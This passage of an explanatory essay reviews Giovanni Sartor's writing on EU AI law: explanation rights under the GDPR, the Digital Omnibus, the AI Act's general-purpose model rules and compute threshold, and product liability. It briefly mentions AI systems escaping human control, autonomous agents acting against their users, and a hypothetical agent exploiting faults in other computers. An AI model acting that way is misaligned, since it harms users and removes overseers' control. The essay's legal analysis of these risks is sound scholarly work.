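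Sartor and Lagioia considered both readings possible and suspected that the legislators had not made up their minds. They recommended that controllers be required to explain individual decisions where the technology allows it and the cost is reasonable given the benefit. The explanation could be fairly general, as long as it lets the person contest the result.

In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage to a woman who has an average income and is still repaying an earlier mortgage. The bank would have approved the new one if she had either earned much more or not had the earlier mortgage. Sartor and Lagioia would give the earlier mortgage as the reason, because her income is normal and does not explain why her case ended differently from most.

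In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The company could instead show how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the explanation in the mortgage example. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

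The judgment decides the main question in favour of Malgieri and Comandé. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whom Sartor and Lagioia quote on this point, had recognised that a court might derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision. The Court did not adopt Sartor and Lagioia's condition that an explanation be technically possible and reasonable in cost. Sartor and Lagioia point out that one can change a single input to an opaque system, such as the applicant's address, and see whether the output changes. This gives people some of the information they need even when nobody can interpret the neural network, so this difference matters less than it might seem.

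Sartor and Lagioia did not expect too much from explanations, though. Like consent, explanations rely on the initiative of people with little time or expertise, and someone who finds a flaw may still not get a better decision. Sartor and Lagioia therefore wanted people to be able to sue collectively. An EU directive adopted later in 2020 allows qualified organisations to bring collective actions, including for breaches of the GDPR.

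### Vague rules and heavy fines

Many of the GDPR's key terms are open-ended. A controller must decide whether a new purpose is "compatible", whether its interests are "legitimate" and whether its safeguards are "suitable". This often means weighing competing interests and guessing at future risks, and a wrong answer can lead to a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Sartor and Lagioia worry that small companies will abandon projects rather than protect data better. They propose more guidance from the authorities, a way to ask for non-binding advice in advance, and precautions that vary with the risk and the controller's means.

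Their concern is plausible, but they infer it from incentives and give no count of abandoned projects. The slow arrival of guidance does support them, since the Board published its opinion on AI models four and a half years after they had asked for such help.

Other critics think that guidance would not be enough. The policy paper *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* predicted that the GDPR would put European companies at a disadvantage against North American and Asian competitors while doing little for consumers, and called for reform. Sartor and Lagioia reply that a flexible interpretation avoids this disadvantage, but that only helps companies that are unsure whether they are allowed to reuse their data, not those that know they aren't.

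### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital legislation. The package's changes to the AI Act are in force, but those to the GDPR are not.

Under one proposal, which drew on *EDPS v SRB*, data would not have counted as personal for any entity that could identify people only illegally or with disproportionate effort, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, agreed a position on 21 October 2026 that kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council instead proposed a new article that would move the test of identifiability from the recitals into the binding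 text and ask the Board for an opinion on pseudonymisation. This is close to Sartor and Lagioia's 2020 recommendation to keep the rule and add guidance. The Commission also wanted to change Article 22, but the Council's first draft dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The more disputed proposal would let companies rely on legitimate interests, without consent, when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People would keep their right to object (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In April 2026 the member states still opposed the proposal, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They accepted a version of it in October.

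In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, and that the right to object adds nothing because people already have it. It is correct about the right to object, but it is less clear that companies would always prevail, because the Council's text refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which requires weighing a company's interests against the person's. noyb also argues that most EU companies lack the data and capital to compete with American ones, so looser rules would mainly help the Americans. If so, the GDPR is not the main obstacle to European AI.

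Sartor and Lagioia's position supports half of the proposal. They would let companies train models on the basis of legitimate interests, but they wanted consent for profiling, which happens when a company operates a system. An article that treats development and operation alike removes the distinction on which they based their argument.

The groups in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, so as of December 2026 the text can still change.

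### Targeting, consumer tools and platforms

Sartor wrote two other papers for Parliament, a briefing in January 2019 on AI's challenges for citizens and consumers and a study in April 2020 on digital services. Both deal with manipulation through targeted messages, which Sartor and Lagioia also describe in the GDPR study. A system learns what type of consumer someone is and which advertisements work on that type, then sends the advertisements most likely to make the person buy. Political campaigns can do the same with voters. The GDPR lets people object to profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason, but they have to know about this right and use it. The GDPR also does not define the boundary between legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

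Sartor's more hopeful proposal is to give consumers AI of their own, for example to block tracking or detect unlawful practices. He and his colleagues built such a tool, CLAUDETTE, which scans online terms of service for clauses that may be unfair under EU consumer law. In tests on fifty contracts, it found about four-fifths of the clauses that lawyers had marked. It is probably most useful to consumer organisations, which can check the flagged clauses and go to court, whereas a single customer who learns that a clause is unfair still has to accept the terms or give up the service.

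The April 2020 study also covers platforms that use AI to detect unlawful content. Under an EU directive from 2000, a platform is not liable for unlawful content its users post unless it knows about the content and fails to remove it promptly. If platforms lost this protection by searching for such content, they would have a reason not to search. Sartor argued that platforms should keep the protection when they play an active role, and that their liability should depend on whether they took reasonable precautions. The Digital Services Act of 2022 adopts part of this approach, so a platform no longer risks losing its protection merely by searching in good faith.

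It remains unclear whether a platform knows that a post is unlawful when its software has flagged the post but no employee has seen it. Under Sartor's 2009 definitions, the software could believe that the post is unlawful, and his rule for contracts would let that belief count against the platform. But detection software makes many mistakes, so if every flag counted as knowledge, platforms would have a strong reason to delete lawful posts too.

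## The AI Act, general-purpose models and the new liability rules

### Forecasts from 2009 and 2020

The software agents in Sartor's early examples buy chairs and sell jewellery. At the end of his 2009 article, he considered what might happen if people came to depend on such agents for almost everything. He took the worry from Hegel, whose master becomes passive because he relies on a slave to get everything he wants. Sartor answered that machines were "very far away" from replacing humans in creative tasks, and expected the two to cooperate in the meantime.

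Seventeen years later, machines do some of that creative work. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1991. In music, the streaming service Deezer (October 2026) counted nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated uploads a day in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, but these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations.

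In the 2020 GDPR study, Sartor and Lagioia discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with most human cognitive skills at a human level or above. Such a system might improve itself very quickly and escape human control, and its relation to humans would then be roughly like that of humans to animals. They called this "a very serious problem", but thought it was too early for policy because general intelligence was decades away and people needed more experience with advanced AI to judge the risk.

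The estimate of decades now looks much too confident. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the models behind them can translate contracts and prove theorems. Whether these models already meet the study's definition depends on how much weight one gives to the skills they lack. The need for experience was a better reason to wait, but legislators did not wait long. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the EU published the final Act in July 2024.

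### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates AI systems by how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people's credit, must meet requirements such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Some other systems, including chatbots, are subject only to transparency requirements, and the rest are subject to almost no requirements.

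General-purpose AI models do not fit this scheme because they can do many different tasks, so the Act regulates them separately. Their providers must document how they trained and tested the models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation for ten years.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, including with inputs designed to expose weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

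### The 2025 article on general-purpose models

Sartor discussed these rules with the legal scholars Giovanni De Gregorio and Giuseppe Muto in a short article, *GPAI e AI Act* (De Gregorio, Muto and Sartor, 2025). They start from the observation that general-purpose systems perform well in many fields but remain unreliable. These systems can produce false, biased or illegal content, and nobody can find all their defects in advance because their inner workings aren't fully visible.

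The article distinguishes four kinds of risk:

- malicious use, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks;
- malfunction, such as errors in critical settings;
- systemic effects on jobs, competition, the environment, privacy and copyright;
- loss of control, especially over autonomous agents that act against the interests of their users or of society.

De Gregorio and colleagues then argue that technical safeguards do not deal with these risks well enough. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor them after release, with limited results. Tests and audits are incomplete, partly because outsiders have too little access to the models and their data. They therefore argue for legislation, and their case includes loss of control, which the 2020 study had treated as a matter for the future. But they don't explain how duties on the provider of a model would restrain an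 agent that another company builds on it.

In summarizing the Act, they mistakenly write that its duties on documentation and copyright do not extend to open-source models without systemic risk. The Act exempts those models from the documentation duties, but their providers still need a copyright policy.

### Is computing power a good measure of risk?

De Gregorio and colleagues agree with critics who find the threshold too crude. A count of operations does not reflect a model's architecture, the quality of its training data, the setting in which people use it or how several systems interact. The threshold can therefore miss small models that are dangerous and catch large ones that are harmless. It will also become outdated quickly. The Commission can change it without new legislation, but De Gregorio and colleagues see this as confirmation that the approach is unstable.

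Recent evidence supports the point about ageing. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

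But that figure is ten times the EU threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that 10^26 was the threshold in an American framework. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be below the American threshold but at five times the European one, so Kaplan's statement does not show that any leading Claude model escaped the presumption of systemic risk.

The trend matters more than the 2026 figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later, so a developer could match the models that the legislators had in mind while staying far below the threshold. Whether this is a gap depends on the purpose of the rule. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities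 that match those of the most advanced models, which a 2024-level model no longer has, though such a model could still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Covering too many models may be the bigger problem under the Act's own definition. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and most of them can hardly be among the most advanced.

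The threshold is less rigid than the article suggests. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it, after considering criteria such as the quality of the data, the number of users and how autonomously the model can act. The decision can therefore take into account several of the factors that De Gregorio and colleagues find missing. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 defence of such rules, recommends a similar approach, with the count of operations as a first filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures. A developer also knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, but can test a model's capabilities only once some version of the model exists.

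### Many authorities and overlapping laws

National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, and each member state sets its own penalties. De Gregorio and colleagues fear that companies will look for the most lenient state. The Act caps fines, for example at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, but it sets no minimum, so penalties can still be lenient in some states.

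The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. De Gregorio and colleagues see why a few global companies should face a single supervisor, but they expect tension over who is responsible for what and whether the AI Office has enough staff and money. For example, if a recruitment tool discriminates because of the model it runs on, a national authority may be responsible for the tool while the AI Office supervises the model. Amendments in 2026 gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but left this division in place.

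Sartor examined enforcement at greater length with Hans-W. Micklitz, a scholar of European private law. *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) describes a system in which companies largely apply the law to themselves, while hundreds of national authorities check on them and exchange information. Micklitz and Sartor propose using AI for some of this work, such as handling communication between authorities and processing information about how AI systems are designed and used. Sartor had made a similar proposal for consumers with CLAUDETTE. Using AI to sort documents is sensible, but relying on it to decide whether a system complies is riskier, since the authority's own software may be as unreliable and opaque as the systems it checks.

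Micklitz and Sartor also note that the Act requires only measures that reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This is the lowest of three levels of protection that lawyers distinguish, below the state of science and technology. The low standard makes the weakness of current testing more serious, because a provider could follow accepted practice and still miss a danger that researchers already know about.

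They were less accurate in saying that companies had no incentive to adopt codes of practice. Under the Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can rely on an approved code to show that it complies. Casonato (2025) reports that most large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Meta, have signed the code. Casonato's piece, *AI Act*, introduces the journal forum in which Sartor's article with De Gregorio and Muto appeared.

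De Gregorio and colleagues are also concerned about how the Act fits with other laws. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT in 2023 over its use of personal data, which showed that a model can also face action under the GDPR. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to manage risks such as disinformation, so a company that builds a model into such a platform may face similar duties under both Acts.

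On copyright, they cite *Kneschke v LAION*, a 2024 case in which a Hamburg court allowed a research organisation to copy a photograph while building a dataset. They infer that developers may use protected works only for non-commercial research. That inference is too narrow, because EU law also permits commercial text and data mining unless the rightholder has opted out. The AI Act requires providers to respect these opt-outs.

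### Too demanding or too uncertain?

De Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the rules on general-purpose models are ambitious and fragile. They regard the rules as unprecedented progress, but think their success depends on enforcement and coordination with other EU law.

Other critics object to the burden of complying with the Act. Casonato mentions an open letter from companies including Meta, Siemens and Spotify, and a call by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. He also cites the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who hold that compliance is not disproportionately difficult. Their answer doesn't address the uncertainty that worries both the companies and Sartor's group, because a company may be able to afford every test the Act requires and still not know which tests will satisfy the authorities.

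Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, trace some of the difficulty to the Act's combination of product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that this combination can fail if legislators ignore how different the two traditions are. For instance, engineers can test whether a toaster overheats, but they have no comparable test for whether a recruitment system respects human dignity.

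### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU has since postponed part of the Act. Parliament adopted its position on the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amendments, which are part of the Digital Omnibus, have been in force since 27 July. The Act's main dates are now as follows.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
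|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

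The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved back sixteen months, and the deadline for those in regulated products moved back a year, partly because the official technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others.

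Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give companies more time. She is right that a later deadline does not lighten the duties. But if the standards are ready by December 2027, companies will at least have a clearer idea of how to comply.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models, so providers could follow the code of practice but could not get the presumption of conformity that comes with following a standard.

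### Product liability for software

The main EU legislation entitling victims to compensation is the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The AI Act gives victims no such right. A revised version of the directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, but not open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

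A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that controls a product through software updates cannot avoid liability merely because the defect appeared later. It can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

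Victims can rarely show what went wrong inside a neural network, so the directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The AI Act contains such requirements, so postponing its high-risk rules also delays some of the help this presumption could give victims.

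Much of this fits Sartor's view that users should not pay for bugs in code they cannot read, and that the cost should fall on whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. If a defect in an agent's underlying model causes harm, the victim may be able to claim from the model's developer, as the maker of a component, as well as from the company that built the agent.

But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes property used solely for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes even in part. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but a company that loses its customer list has none under the directive. The computer that crashes in Sartor's "price offered Euro 75" example probably belongs to a business, so the directive would not cover that case either.

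Suppose the message instead crashed someone's home computer and destroyed their private files. An agent that looks for faults in other computers and exploits them is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but one that sends an ordinary price offer is not. A court could therefore distinguish the two cases, as Sartor wanted, without deciding what either agent intended, though the manufacturer would pay rather than the user. This weakens his claim that the law needs the agent's intentions to tell them apart. The victim would still have to show that the agent was exploiting a fault, and the best evidence might be a record of its plans.

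### What remains for national law

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

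The proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove a user's carelessness, a difficulty Sartor raised in 2009. It would not have adopted his solution of making users answer for what their agents intended, because it still required a person or company to be at fault.

National law therefore still decides most of the questions in Sartor's theory, including whether a seller can cancel the sale of the gold ring and whether a user must pay when an agent harms a business without being defective. His analogy with employers would give different answers in different countries. In Italy, an employer is liable however carefully it acted, while in Germany it can generally avoid this liability towards strangers by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with care. A German court that treated software agents like employees would come close to the duty of supervision that Sartor considered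 too weak.
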